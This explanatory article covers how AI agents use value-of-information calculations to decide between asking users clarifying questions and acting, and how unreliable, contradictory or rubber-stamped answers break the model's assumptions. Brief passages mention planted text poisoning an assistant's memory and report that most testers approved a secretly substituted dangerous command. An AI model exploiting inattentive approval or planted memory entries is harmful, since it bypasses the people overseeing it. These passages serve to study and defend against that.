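# When users break the assumptions behind an AI agent's choice to ask or proceed

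## How does an agent calculate whether to ask, and what does it assume about the user?

An AI agent is a program, now usually one that runs on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person, such as searching, booking and writing. Requests to agents often leave out details. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a flight to London but doesn't mention a budget, departure time or layover preference. The agent can ask a clarifying question or proceed on its best guess. Asking takes the user's time and attention, and an agent that asks about everything saves the user no work. But a wrong guess can leave the user with a ticket they cannot use.

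Neither "always ask" nor "never ask" is a sensible policy, because some gaps in a request matter much more than others. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) describes a user who wants an image of a robot relaxing under a tree. The request leaves open the kind of tree and the colour of the robot. The user may well have a faint preference about both, but probably not one worth typing out. In the paper's other examples, the gaps matter more to the user. One is a trip to an unfamiliar city, where visitors tend to want either museums or restaurants, and another is an email that could be long and polite or short and direct.

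Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has a standard tool for deciding whether to ask, called the *value of information*. This is the expected gain in the value of the agent's action from hearing an answer before acting. If the gain outweighs the drawbacks of asking, the agent should ask. Several research groups have recently built language-model agents that do this calculation explicitly, mostly with good results in their own tests. The calculation assumes that the user knows what they want, reports it with known reliability, and is not changed by the exchange.

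### Belief, utility and the worth of an answer

The user's *intent* $\theta$ is what they want from the request. The standard model treats it as fixed and hidden from the agent. The agent has a *belief* $b(\theta)$, which assigns a probability to each possible intent. The *utility* $U(\theta,a)$ measures how good action $a$ is for a user with intent $\theta$. The *response model* $p(y \mid q,\theta)$ is the probability that a user with intent $\theta$ answers $y$ to question $q$. Each question has a cost $c$, in the same units as the utility, for the effort of reading and answering it.

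An agent that acts at once should take the action with the highest expected utility, so the value of acting now is

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a).$$

If the agent asks $q$ and hears $y$, Bayes' rule turns $b$ into an updated belief $b_y$. Intents that made $y$ a likely answer gain probability and the others lose it. Before asking, the agent does not know which answer will come, but the response model and the current belief together fix the probability of each one: $p(y \mid q,b) = \sum_\theta p(y \mid q,\theta)\,b(\theta)$. The value of information is the expected value of the best action after the answer, minus the value of the best action now:

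$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q,b)\,V(b_y) \;-\; V(b).$$

The *net value of asking* is $\mathrm{VoI}(q) - c$. Under the standard rule, the agent asks only when this is positive. If several questions qualify, it picks the one with the highest net value.

Suppose a user asks for a weekend hotel and the request has two readings. Reading A, a hotel in the centre, has probability 0.7, and reading B, a hotel by the sea, has probability 0.3. The right hotel is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 1. Without asking, booking A has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7 and booking B has an expected value of 3, so A is the better choice. If the agent asks "centre or sea?" and the user always answers correctly, the agent always books the right hotel, which is worth 10. The value of information is therefore 10 − 7 = 3. Subtracting 1 for the question leaves a net value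 of 2, so the agent should ask.

All of that gain comes from the three cases in ten in which the answer changes the booking. In the other seven, the user spends a point of effort confirming what the agent would have done anyway. When the likelier reading has probability $p$ and the right action is worth $S$, a perfect answer is worth $(1-p)S$. If the right action is worth 10 points and asking takes 1 point of effort, asking is worthwhile until the agent is 90% sure. If the right action is worth only 3 points, an answer is worth 0.9 to an agent that is 70% sure, so the agent should go ahead without asking. A rule based on confidence alone, such as "ask whenever you are less than 80% sure", would make the 70%-sure agent ask in both cases.

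Calculating the agent's expected regret also gives the figure of 3. An agent that books A without asking has a 0.3 probability of forgoing 10 points, so its expected regret is 3. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses this equality to model how people choose between asking for clarification and acting under uncertainty. It credits the underlying quantity, the expected value of *perfect* information, to the statisticians Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer. This value is the most that any question about the hotel can be worth.

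An answer that would not change the agent's action has no value, even if the agent had no idea what the answer would be. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) applies this principle in Ask2Decide, a benchmark for agents. Each task is an optimisation problem, so a solver can work out the best plan with and without a given fact. A simulated human operator holds the facts that the agent lacks, and the solver labels each one with the regret that can arise if it stays unknown. The benchmark also includes control facts, called twins, that make no difference to the plan. Whether a question was worth asking can therefore be computed, while other benchmarks might rely on annotators' opinions.

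Park and colleagues model a population of users and show that an agent sometimes does best by asking no questions. Each user has $n$ yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but each preference departs from the group's taste with probability $p$. The agent asks about $k$ preferences, guesses the rest, and scores one point for every preference it gets right, minus one point per question. With three preferences and two groups of equal size, guessing all three blind gets 1.5 right on average. If the agent asks one question, the point it loses for asking cancels the point it gains for that preference, but the answer is a clue to the user's group, so the agent guesses each of the other two correctly with probability $(1-p)^2+p^2$. That beats guessing blind only when $p$ is below about 0.15. Above that, tastes within a group vary too much for one answer to reveal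 much about the others. If nine in ten users belong to the same group, asking about any of the three preferences doesn't raise the average score at any $p$, because the majority's taste is already such a good guess.

### Why information cannot hurt in this model

Before subtracting the cost, the value of information is never negative. The hotel example shows why. Let $p$ now be the probability of reading A. Booking A is worth $10p$ and booking B is worth $10(1-p)$, each a straight line in $p$. The agent chooses the booking worth more, so the value of acting, $V(p)$, is a V-shaped curve that falls from 10 at $p = 0$ to 5 at $p = 0.5$ and climbs back to 10 at $p = 1$. The maximum of a set of straight lines is always *convex*, meaning that a line segment joining any two points on the curve never passes below the curve.

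Asking moves the belief along the horizontal axis. From 0.7 it jumps to 1 with probability 0.7 and to 0 with probability 0.3. The average of where it lands is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, exactly where it started. This holds for any question, as long as the agent updates by Bayes' rule and the answers come as often as it predicts: the updated beliefs average out to the old one. Jensen's inequality, a general fact about convex functions, then gives the result. The average of the function's values is at least its value at the average:

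$$\mathbb{E}_y\,[V(b_y)] \;\ge\; V(\mathbb{E}_y[b_y]) = V(b).$$

In the example, the left side is 10 and the right side is 7. The two sides are equal when every possible answer leads to the same action.

A second proof needs no geometry. Ahmed and Salow explain it in *Don't Look Now* with an analogy from taxation. A government that wants to maximise total income can either impose one tax regime on the whole country or choose the best regime for each state. Choosing state by state does at least as well in every state, so it cannot do worse overall. The states correspond to the possible answers, and the tax regimes correspond to the agent's actions. An agent that waits for the answer can choose its action to suit that answer, and it can always take the action it would have taken anyway. Ahmed and Salow add that the gain holds only in expectation, so a tip about a horse race may still mislead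 on the day.

The result is usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967, but the ideas are older. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) discussed the value of evidence. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) measured the value of information by imagining a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity before a decision. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* traces the theorem further back, to Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics and to two unpublished manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) adds a neglected paper from 1931.

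Skyrms also states the proof's assumptions. The decision maker must be sure that it will update correctly on whatever it learns and then choose the best action, and finding out must not change the facts. He illustrates the second assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott asks whether he is sure it is dry, Costello says yes, he lit it a little while ago to check. His check was accurate, but it used up the match. Ahmed and Salow state this condition more generally, saying that looking may change the agent's beliefs about the events on which success depends but must not change the events themselves.

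### Carrying out the calculation with a language model

An agent that talks to people has to estimate the probabilities from the conversation. Dong and colleagues get all of them by prompting an ordinary language model, with no extra training. One round of their method works as follows.

1. The model states its belief. A prompt asks it for a probability distribution over the possible intents, given the request and the conversation so far.
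2. The model proposes a handful of questions, five in the guessing games. All are closed questions (yes-or-no or multiple choice), because the formula sums over possible answers and so needs a short list of them.
3. The model plays the user. For each candidate intent it predicts how someone with that intent would reply to each question. Weighting these replies by the belief gives the probability of each answer.
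4. For each possible answer, the method adds the imagined question and reply to the conversation and prompts the model for its belief again. It computes the value of the best action under each new belief and averages over the answers.
5. The method subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question. If the best question still has a positive net value, the agent asks it, takes in the real answer and starts another round. Otherwise it acts. A fixed maximum number of questions also ends the dialogue.

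Step 4 departs from the textbook method because the model re-estimates its beliefs instead of applying Bayes' rule. The new beliefs need not average out to the old one, so the guarantee that information cannot hurt does not strictly apply to the numbers the agent computes. The method also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that are valuable only when asked together.

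Dong and colleagues tested the method with two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One task was a game of 20 Questions with two levels of stakes: guessing one of 100 animals, worth 1 point, and diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real doctor-patient chats, worth 10 points. Another was predicting which of three flights a user would choose, given five earlier choices. The last was online shopping, with details deliberately removed from the user's request. They compared the method with an agent that never asked, one that asked a fixed number of questions, one told to ask when unsure, and one that asked until its stated confidence passed a threshold. They tuned the fixed number and the threshold separately for each task and cost, while the value-of-information agent needed no tuning.

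Two dialogues, each with a cost of 0.05 per question, illustrate the stopping rule. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions because the next one was worth no more than it cost. It correctly guessed alpaca with only 55% confidence. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold continued to question 17 and made the same guess. In the medical case, the threshold agent reached 90% after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. Another question was still worth 0.70 at that point, fourteen times its cost. The value-of-information agent continued to question 13 and changed the diagnosis to constipation.

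According to the paper, the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Its largest lead was 1.36 points (5.01 against 3.65), on the 20 Questions task with Gemini at a cost of 0.05 per question. Some of the matches were narrow losses. With the OpenAI model and a cost of 0.01, for example, the method scored 14.14, while a fixed schedule of up to 20 questions scored 14.40. At higher costs the method lost outright. It scored 1.38 at 0.10 per question, compared with 2.28 for the best threshold agent, and −0.96 at 0.20, where an agent that never asked scored 0.

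Unless the runs were unlucky, this last result means the agent overestimated how much the answers would help. An agent with accurate beliefs asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost, so on average it should never end up worse off than if it had acted at once. The paper's own check supports this explanation, since the models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases.

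### REVOIR and the conditions in its proof

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that, unlike the one above, does not need a list of possible intents written in advance. Instead, a language model writes a few one-sentence hypotheses about what the user means and scores how well each fits the conversation. In the question-answering task there are five hypotheses, and the scores, scaled to add up to 1, serve as the belief. The model then drafts five candidate questions and simulates one reply to each under every hypothesis. For each reply, it revises the belief, drafts a response and grades that response against the hypotheses. The user sets how many words they are willing to read and write per message, and the method penalizes messages for length only when they exceed that number. It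 can also account for the possibility that the user will correct a wrong action afterwards.

The paper defines "value of information" slightly differently, as the expected value of acting once the answer is in, without subtracting the value of acting now. In the hotel example, this value is 10. REVOIR subtracts the cost of 1 and compares the result, 9, with the 7 from acting at once. Both definitions lead to the same decision.

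The main comparison uses ADAPT, a simulated household in which the agent prepares meals for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The score is the share of those preferences that the finished meal meets. With descriptions of some example users in its prompt, REVOIR scored 59% for those users and 56% for new ones. A policy that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task scored 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an agent that always asks by about 6 percentage points, which is surprising if extra information cannot hurt. The example users probably explain the difference, because without them REVOIR scored about 50%, the same as the agent that always asks, with an eleventh as many questions.

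Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also compared REVOIR with methods that ask in order to reduce uncertainty, whether or not the user's answer would affect the response. They used ambiguous factual questions, such as "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?", a film with several remakes. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, those methods gave answers of nearly the same quality as REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Without REVOIR's calculation, the same model asked very little once its reasoning effort rose above the lowest settings, and its answers got worse. With a small Llama model, drawing 20 samples and taking a majority vote on whether to ask scored slightly higher than REVOIR at its best (0.564 against 0.553) but used more than three times as much computation.

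The paper's appendix restates the proof from Jensen's inequality and specifies when it applies. The agent must have the same finite set of actions available before and after the question. It must update by Bayes' rule, and the answers must follow its own predictive distribution. For example, if it expects "by the sea" 30% of the time, users must say so 30% of the time. The question must also change only the agent's information, so each action must be worth as much to the user as it was before.

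A further result covers agents that cannot search all actions and rely on a model to propose a few. Suppose rewards span a range $D$, and each of $K$ independent proposals fails to land within $\varepsilon$ of the best action with probability at most $\delta$. Then the expected value after the answer falls short of the ideal by at most $\varepsilon + (D-\varepsilon)\delta^K$. In the hotel example, $D$ is 10. If the agent makes a single proposal after hearing the answer and names the wrong hotel one time in five, the expected reward is 8 instead of 10. The answer is then worth 1, which only offsets the penalty for asking. With two proposals and a reliable choice between them, the expected reward rises to 9.6. So an agent can waste a good answer by proposing poor actions, even if its assumptions about the user hold.

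### What the calculation assumes about the user

The math requires some of the following assumptions, and the rest come from how researchers set up the response model and the simulated users.

1. A fixed intent exists. In REVOIR's formal set-up the intent is there before the user has typed anything, and everything later in the conversation is evidence about it. In the flight task of Dong and colleagues, the prompt for two of the comparison methods has the user declare "My preferences are fixed".

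2. The user knows that intent. Park and colleagues assume this openly, although the person in their image example may be unable to put her preferences into words. The language model that plays the user in REVOIR's question-answering tests works from the instruction "You know exactly what you meant", and the authors varied this only in a side test with inattentive users.

3. The answer reports the intent with a reliability that the agent knows. The formula does not require perfect answers. It does require a response model with the right error rate in it. Dong and colleagues have the model predict a patient's replies from the typical presentation of each disease, which is a reasonable guess and will be wrong for atypical patients. When the response model is wrong, asking still looks harmless by the agent's own reckoning, while the real average result can fall below that of acting at once.

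4. Answers agree over time. The belief update multiplies in the probability of each new message, always with respect to the same intent. If a user asks for the centre on Monday and the sea on Tuesday, the agent can only conclude that at least one of the two answers was a slip.

5. Asking changes neither the intent nor the user's later behaviour. Apart from the answer, the only effect of a question that the model allows is its cost $c$. A user who had never thought about the sea until the agent mentioned it, and who now wants to go there, is outside the model altogether.

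## What happens when answers are sometimes wrong?

In the hotel example, asking "centre or sea?" is worth 3 points because the user always answers correctly. Real people sometimes give an answer that points to the wrong intent, and the *answer error rate*, $e$, is the probability that they do. This rate is easy to include in the calculation but harder to estimate, partly because people make mistakes for different reasons.

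A user who wants a hotel by the sea may tap "centre" by accident. Another may choose "by the sea" because they think it means "with a view of the sea", although a tall hotel in the centre would suit them best. A wedding guest may choose "centre" because they wrongly believe that a beach wedding is taking place in town. And if the agent proposes a booking instead of asking, a busy user may press "approve" without reading it. Asking again will probably correct the accidental tap, but the wedding guest will give the same wrong answer.

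### How often people answer wrongly

*An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020) measured how often users gave wrong answers to a product-search system's questions. Each participant read the description of an Amazon product, which then disappeared from the screen. The system asked about one feature at a time, and the participant answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" to whether it was relevant to the product. The researchers could check every answer against the description. In one group of 53 people, 17.3% of answers were wrong, compared with 12.2% in another group of 48. Just under 10% of answers in each group were "not sure".

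For the first group, the system replaced each wrong answer with the correct one without telling the participants. For the second, it used the answers as given. Participants answered an average of 11.4 questions per product in the first group and 21 in the second. In the first group, 77% stopped because they had found the product and 14% because they were tired, compared with 38% and 34% in the second. The groups contained different people, so some of the gap may have other causes, but Zou and colleagues think wrong answers distorted the ranking and kept the right product off the screen for longer.

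The participants had to remember a product that somebody else had picked, so their error rate may not carry over to people shopping for themselves. A board game gives a cleaner measurement because the person answering can always see the truth. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2026) had 42 people play Collaborative Battleship in pairs. One player, the Captain, faces an 8×8 grid that hides four ships and on each turn either fires at a square or asks a question, with at most 40 shots and 15 questions per game. The other, the Spotter, sees the whole board but can only answer yes or no. Both earn more when the team hits ships with few misses, so the Spotter has a reason to answer carefully.

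The 21 pairs played 126 games. Annotators then worked out the correct answer to each question, and the researchers kept the 931 questions on which the annotators agreed. The Spotters answered 92.5% of these correctly. The figure for all questions is probably lower, since the questions the annotators disagreed on are likely to be hard for players too.

Grand and colleagues also gave the questions to 15 language models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people and three of the models. "With code" means the model reasoned step by step and wrote a short program to compute the answer from the board.

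| Who answered | All questions | Simple | Dependent on earlier talk | Vague | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.5 | 92.8 | 96.2 | 81.6 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o | 67.7 | 72.8 | 59.2 | 62.7 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o with code | 88.8 | 95.3 | 77.0 | 80.4 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86.8 | 89.3 | 83.6 | 84.3 | 81.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 with code | 94.4 | 97.7 | 89.2 | 92.2 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5 | 92.4 | 97.0 | 86.9 | 86.3 | 73.7 |
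| GPT-5 with code | 94.0 | 98.0 | 87.8 | 90.2 | 73.7 |

People did best on questions that relied on the earlier conversation, such as "is it in either row c or e?", where "it" is a ship the Captain has just asked about. The models did worse on these questions than on simple ones. So a model can match people's overall accuracy while making different mistakes, which matters when researchers use a model to simulate the user.

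People did worst on vague questions, although there were only 49 of them. When one Captain asked "Is red close to green?", the Spotter said no and every annotator said yes. The players had different ideas of "close". Some wrong answers helped. After one Spotter wrongly said that the orange ship was vertical, the Captain's next shot hit the green ship.

### What an unreliable answer is worth

A user with error rate $e$ is like a perfectly accurate user on a faulty line that swaps "centre" and "sea" with probability $e$. Statisticians call the received answer a *garbling* of the original, because anyone who has the original could produce the garbled version by adding noise, without knowing anything more about the truth.

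A garbled answer can never be more valuable than the clean one. An agent with the clean answer could toss a suitably biased coin, swap the answer whenever the coin came up heads, and act on the result. It would then do exactly as well as an agent with the garbled answer, and it could also choose to leave the answer alone. *Comparing experiments in discounted problems* (2024) reviews this argument and its harder converse, which goes back to the statistician David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). The converse says that if one source of information is at least as valuable as a second in every decision, the second must be a garbling of the first. The proof in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) starts with a source that isn't a garbling of its rival and shows that in some decision that source does strictly better than the rival.

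Many pairs of sources therefore have no fixed ranking. Blackwell (1953) showed in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that when there are only two possible truths, the comparison depends on two error rates, one for each truth. In the hotel example, if a user always answers correctly when they want the centre but is wrong 30% of the time when they want the sea, their answer is worth 2.1 points. If they are instead wrong 30% of the time when they want the centre and always correct when they want the sea, it is worth 0.9. These two values would swap if the sea were the more likely reading, with probability 0.7. So an agent can't work out what an answer is worth from the overall share of wrong answers alone.

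The calculation is simpler when the error rate is the same for both intents. An agent that books whatever the user says gets the right hotel with probability $1-e$, so its booking is worth $10(1-e)$ on average. Booking the centre without asking is worth 7. The value of information is the difference:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(e) = 10(1-e) - 7 = 3 - 10e.$$

This holds only while the answer "sea" is reliable enough to change the booking. Users who want the sea and say so make up $0.3(1-e)$ of all users, and users who want the centre but say "sea" make up $0.7e$. The two shares are equal at $e = 0.3$. Between 0.3 and 0.7, most people who say "sea" want the centre, so the agent should book the centre whatever the answer, and asking has no value. Above 0.7, answers are wrong so often that the agent could do better by booking the opposite of what users say. Asking also loses the agent 1 point, so it is worthwhile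 only when $3 - 10e$ is greater than 1, which means an error rate below 0.2.

Asking has a net value of 1.25 at the Battleship players' overall error rate of 7.5%, and 0.27 at the 17.3% rate in product search. If the "not sure" replies count as no answer, the agent books the centre for those users. The value of information then falls to 0.98, which makes the net value of asking slightly negative.

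Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove a similar condition for an assistant with a long-term memory, which has to judge whether a new statement about the user's tastes is genuine or comes from text planted by an attacker. If the cost of the question plus the answer error rate is less than the lowest error rate possible without asking, then asking the user beats every rule that never asks. In the hotel example, guessing is wrong 30% of the time and the question costs a tenth of what the right booking is worth, so the condition is $0.1 + e < 0.3$, which gives the same limit of 0.2. Their system asks when its uncertainty about what to do passes a fixed level, without checking the condition first. They set that level so that the system would ask at most once in twelve interactions.

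### Errors the agent has not allowed for

An agent that knows the error rate won't lose points on average by choosing to ask, but an agent that is wrong about the rate can. Suppose users answer wrongly 35% of the time and the agent trusts every answer. It expects 10 points for the right hotel minus 1 for the question, or 9. On average it gets 6.5 − 1 = 5.5, compared with 7 for booking in the centre without asking.

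Asking the question accounts for one point of that loss. The other half point comes from following unreliable answers. At this error rate, about 56% of the users who say "sea" want the centre, and the agent sends them to the coast. An agent that learned the true rate just after asking would ignore the answer and finish with 6. If the true rate is between 0.2 and 0.3, the trusting agent's only mistake is asking, because following the answer is still the best choice once it has one.

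The opposite error is less visible. Suppose an agent assumes that 25% of answers are wrong when only 5% are. It values an answer at 0.5, too little to justify asking, so it books the centre. The answer would really have been worth 2.5, so the agent missed a net gain of 1.5. It may keep making this mistake, because if it never asks, it gets no answers from which to learn that its users are reliable.

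Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR, the value-of-information agent that writes its own hypotheses about what the user means, with a simulated user who dismissed 20% of its questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess". The agent's model of the user did not include such replies. With two Llama models, REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers of the methods compared when the conversation ended with the agent's first answer. With the smaller model, they raised the share of dismissive replies to as much as 90%. REVOIR and a variant that asks questions to reduce uncertainty maintained their performance, while agents that relied on prompting alone got noticeably worse.

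This is encouraging, but a dismissive reply is a mild failure because it contains no false information. If a fifth of hotel users reply dismissively and the rest answer correctly, the agent books the centre for that fifth and the question is still worth 2.4. If a fifth answer wrongly instead, the question is worth 1.

The Battleship agents allow for wrong answers. An agent playing Captain keeps a weighted collection of boards that could be the real one. After each answer, it multiplies the weight of every board that agrees with the answer by $1-\varepsilon$ and the weight of every other board by $\varepsilon$, the assumed error rate, which Grand and colleagues set to 0.1, so no single answer rules out a board. In the hotel example, the same rule would raise the probability of reading B from 0.3 to 0.79 after the answer "sea", while an agent that fully trusted the answer would raise it to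 1. The agent also expects less information from its questions, because a yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit (as much as a fair coin toss), and an error rate of 0.1 lowers that maximum to 0.53 bits. The agent asks when the expected chance of a hit after the answer, reduced by 5% for the delay, is higher than the chance of a hit now.

With these calculations added, Llama-4-Scout, one of the weaker models in the study, went from winning 8% of its matched games against people to winning 82%. Its score for accurate shooting rose from 0.367 to 0.764, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Better planning of shots probably explains most of this improvement, because improving the questions alone barely raised the score. GPT-5 gave all the answers in these games, and the researchers had based the assumed 10% error rate on its measured accuracy, so the games tested an agent whose assumption about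 errors was roughly right.

A single error rate would fit human Spotters less well. They were wrong on 3.8% of questions that relied on earlier conversation and 18.4% of vague ones. In the hotel example, a question would have a net value of 1.62 at the first rate and 0.16 at the second, but an agent that assumed 10% for both would value each at 1. Grand and colleagues suggest that an agent could estimate the rate for each partner. Based on their figures, estimating it for each kind of question also seems worthwhile.

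### Asking again

If mistakes are accidental, repetition should help. Take an error rate of 0.2, at which one answer is worth 1 and asking just breaks even. Suppose the agent asks three times, each answer has its own independent chance of being wrong, and the agent goes with the majority. The majority is right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896,$$

so the booking is worth 8.96 and the value of information rises from 1 to 1.96. But three questions cost 3 points, so the agent would have done better to book the centre at once.

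The agent can do better by asking again only when the first answer would change its plan. If the user says "centre", the agent books the centre. If the user says "sea", the agent asks again and books the sea only if the user repeats it. This strategy is worth 1.64 before subtracting for questions. It needs 1.38 questions on average, because 38% of users say "sea" the first time, so the net gain is 0.26. An agent that looks only one question ahead would miss this gain, because at an error rate of 0.2 a single question has no net benefit.

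This all assumes that the errors are independent. A *persistent error* is one the user repeats when asked again, as the wedding guest would. If all errors are persistent, the second and third answers repeat the first, so three questions are still worth 1 but carry a penalty of 3. Checking every "sea" then loses 0.38 points on average.

An agent also becomes overconfident if it treats repeated answers as independent evidence. At an error rate of 0.2, one answer of "sea" gives sea a probability of 63%, but such an agent would calculate 96% after hearing "sea" three times. The Battleship agents update this way, multiplying in the same factor for every answer, including repeated ones. If a Spotter consistently applied an unusual idea of "close", such an agent could become nearly certain of something false.

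There is little direct evidence on how persistent real errors are, because neither study asked people the same question twice. Zou and colleagues found that mistakes were spread very unevenly over questions, with a small number getting wrong answers almost every time. They suspect these were the ambiguous ones. If nearly everyone misreads a question, asking it again in the same words is unlikely to help, and an agent would do better to rephrase it. The error rate also differed between people and stayed about level as conversations went on.

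### When mistakes are cheap

So far, the error rate has been the same whether the choice matters a great deal to the user or hardly at all. The *Boltzmann* response model, also known as the logistic or softmax model, makes errors rarer as the stakes rise. Economists and AI researchers use it widely. A user with intent $\theta$ gives answer $y$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta U(\theta,y)}$, where $U(\theta,y)$ is how good the result of that answer would be for them. (The $e$ in this formula is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not the error rate.) The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the user picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and at a very high $\beta$ they almost never slip. If the results of two answers differ by $d$ points, the probability of picking the worse one is

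$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta d}}.$$

With $\beta = 0.3$, a user for whom the right hotel is worth 10 points more than the wrong one answers wrongly about 5% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.47 points. A user for whom the difference is only 1 point answers wrongly 43% of the time, but each mistake loses only 1 point, so the expected loss is similar, at 0.43 points.

Under this model, the expected loss from one answer never exceeds about $0.28/\beta$, however much is at stake. At $\beta = 0.3$ that is 0.93 points. An agent that assumes this model can ask about important decisions and rely on the answers, because it expects users to make nearly all their mistakes when the options are almost equally good for them.

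The model is plausible for someone who compares two similar flights and understands both. It fails when the mistake happens before the user compares the options, or without any comparison. Users tap the wrong button about as often when booking a honeymoon as when booking a single night. A user who has misread the question compares the wrong options, and higher stakes may only make them choose more firmly. False beliefs can reverse the model's predictions. If the wedding guest thinks the centre is 10 points better when it is really 10 points worse, then at $\beta = 0.3$ they give the wrong answer 95% of the time, and a higher $\beta$ makes a wrong answer even more likely.

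The timings in the product-search study are weak evidence that many errors are of these other kinds. Participants took 10.8 seconds on average to say "not sure", 7.1 seconds to give a wrong answer and 6.6 seconds to give a right one. If most wrong answers had been close calls, people should have taken longer over them.

An agent that wrongly assumes the Boltzmann model trusts answers most when mistakes would lose the most points. With 1,000 points at stake and $\beta = 0.3$, it would treat the chance of a wrong answer as practically zero. If 5% of answers are actually slips, the average loss is 50 points per answer, which the agent's calculation leaves out.

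### Approving without reading

Many agents ask for permission instead of asking an open question. In the hotel example, the agent would say "I'm going to book the hotel in the centre. OK?" Assume that users who want the centre always approve, and that a share $a$ of the users who want the sea approve anyway. The only errors are then mistaken approvals, so an objection proves that the user wants the sea, but an approval may be very weak evidence that the user wants the centre.

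The request improves the booking only when a user who wants the sea objects, which happens with probability $0.3(1-a)$ and gains 10 points. The value of information is therefore $3(1-a)$. If every user reads the request, it is worth 3, the same as "centre or sea?" with perfect answers. If 90% of the users who should object approve anyway, it is worth 0.3, far less than the effort of reading it. An approval then raises the agent's confidence that the user wants the centre from 0.70 to only

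$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.9} \approx 0.72.$$

At a cost of 1 point, the request is worth making only if fewer than two thirds of these users approve automatically.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the rate at 97%.

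A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the requests. Users would approve 97% of requests if they checked each one carefully and the agent were right 97% of the time, but they would also do so in the hotel example with $a = 0.9$, where the agent is right only 70% of the time. To tell these cases apart, someone has to make requests that deserve a refusal and count how many people refuse.

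In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, which makes $a$ about 0.86. At that rate, the hotel request would be worth 0.41 points. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

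Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission prompts with that classifier, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers also worked in a study environment where a destructive command could not harm their own projects, and developers with a live database at risk might review commands more carefully. A defender of the Boltzmann model could likewise argue that it predicts many errors here because the testers had little at stake. Even so, 86% is far from careful review, and the decline over a session is what one would expect if people were approving out of habit.

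People also miss errors in an assistant's everyday advice. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave people tasks such as choosing earbuds or a flat, each with a few firm requirements, and planted recommendations that broke one requirement. Participants could spot the problem by comparing the recommendation with their instructions, but only six of 21 did so in a pilot study.

Claude Code users approve nearly every command but reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them before it starts work, so asking them to approve a plan often changes what the agent does next. People might read plans because they describe what the agent is about to build, or because there are far fewer plans than commands.

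A request that most people approve automatically can still be worth making if the rare mistake is harmful enough. Suppose one command in a thousand would destroy something worth 10,000 points, and the effort of reading a prompt is equivalent to losing 1 point. Catching every dangerous command would save an average of 10 points per prompt. Catching 13.6% of them would save 1.36 points, just enough to justify reading the prompt. Catching 5%, as testers did late in their sessions, would save only 0.5 points, so the request would no longer be worth making.

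## What if a user's answers contradict each other?

An agent rarely finds out that a single answer was wrong, but it can see when two answers disagree. Suppose the user in the hotel example answers "centre" on Monday and "by the sea" on Thursday. The standard model assumes that the user's intent is fixed, which implies that one of the answers is a mistake. There are at least three other explanations, and they can require a different booking.

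### Four explanations for the same two answers

The user may have tapped the wrong button on one of the two days. They may have changed their mind, perhaps because the weather forecast improved. The agent may have worded the question differently, asking "Do you want to be near the restaurants?" on Monday and "Do you want to be near the beach?" on Thursday, and received a yes to both. Or the answers may contradict each other only because the agent stores one preference for all trips. If the user likes the centre in winter and the sea in summer, and the two answers were about different trips, both are correct.

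With an error rate of 0.1 and the usual starting belief of 0.7 for the centre, the two answers cancel out if the intent is fixed, and the belief returns to 0.7. A third answer would then be worth 2 points, more than the 1 point deducted for asking, so the agent should ask again. If there was instead a 0.3 probability that the user's preference flipped between Monday and Thursday, Thursday's answer counts for more because it concerns the current preference, and the probability of "sea" rises to 0.81. A third answer would then be worth only 0.9 points, so the agent should book the sea without asking again.

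An agent that mistakes changes of mind for slips will therefore ask a needless question here. The opposite mistake is worse, because if preferences are fixed, an agent that allows for changes of mind books the sea with 81% confidence when the true chance that this is right is 30%. It gets 3 points on average, while asking again would have got 8 after subtracting the penalty for asking.

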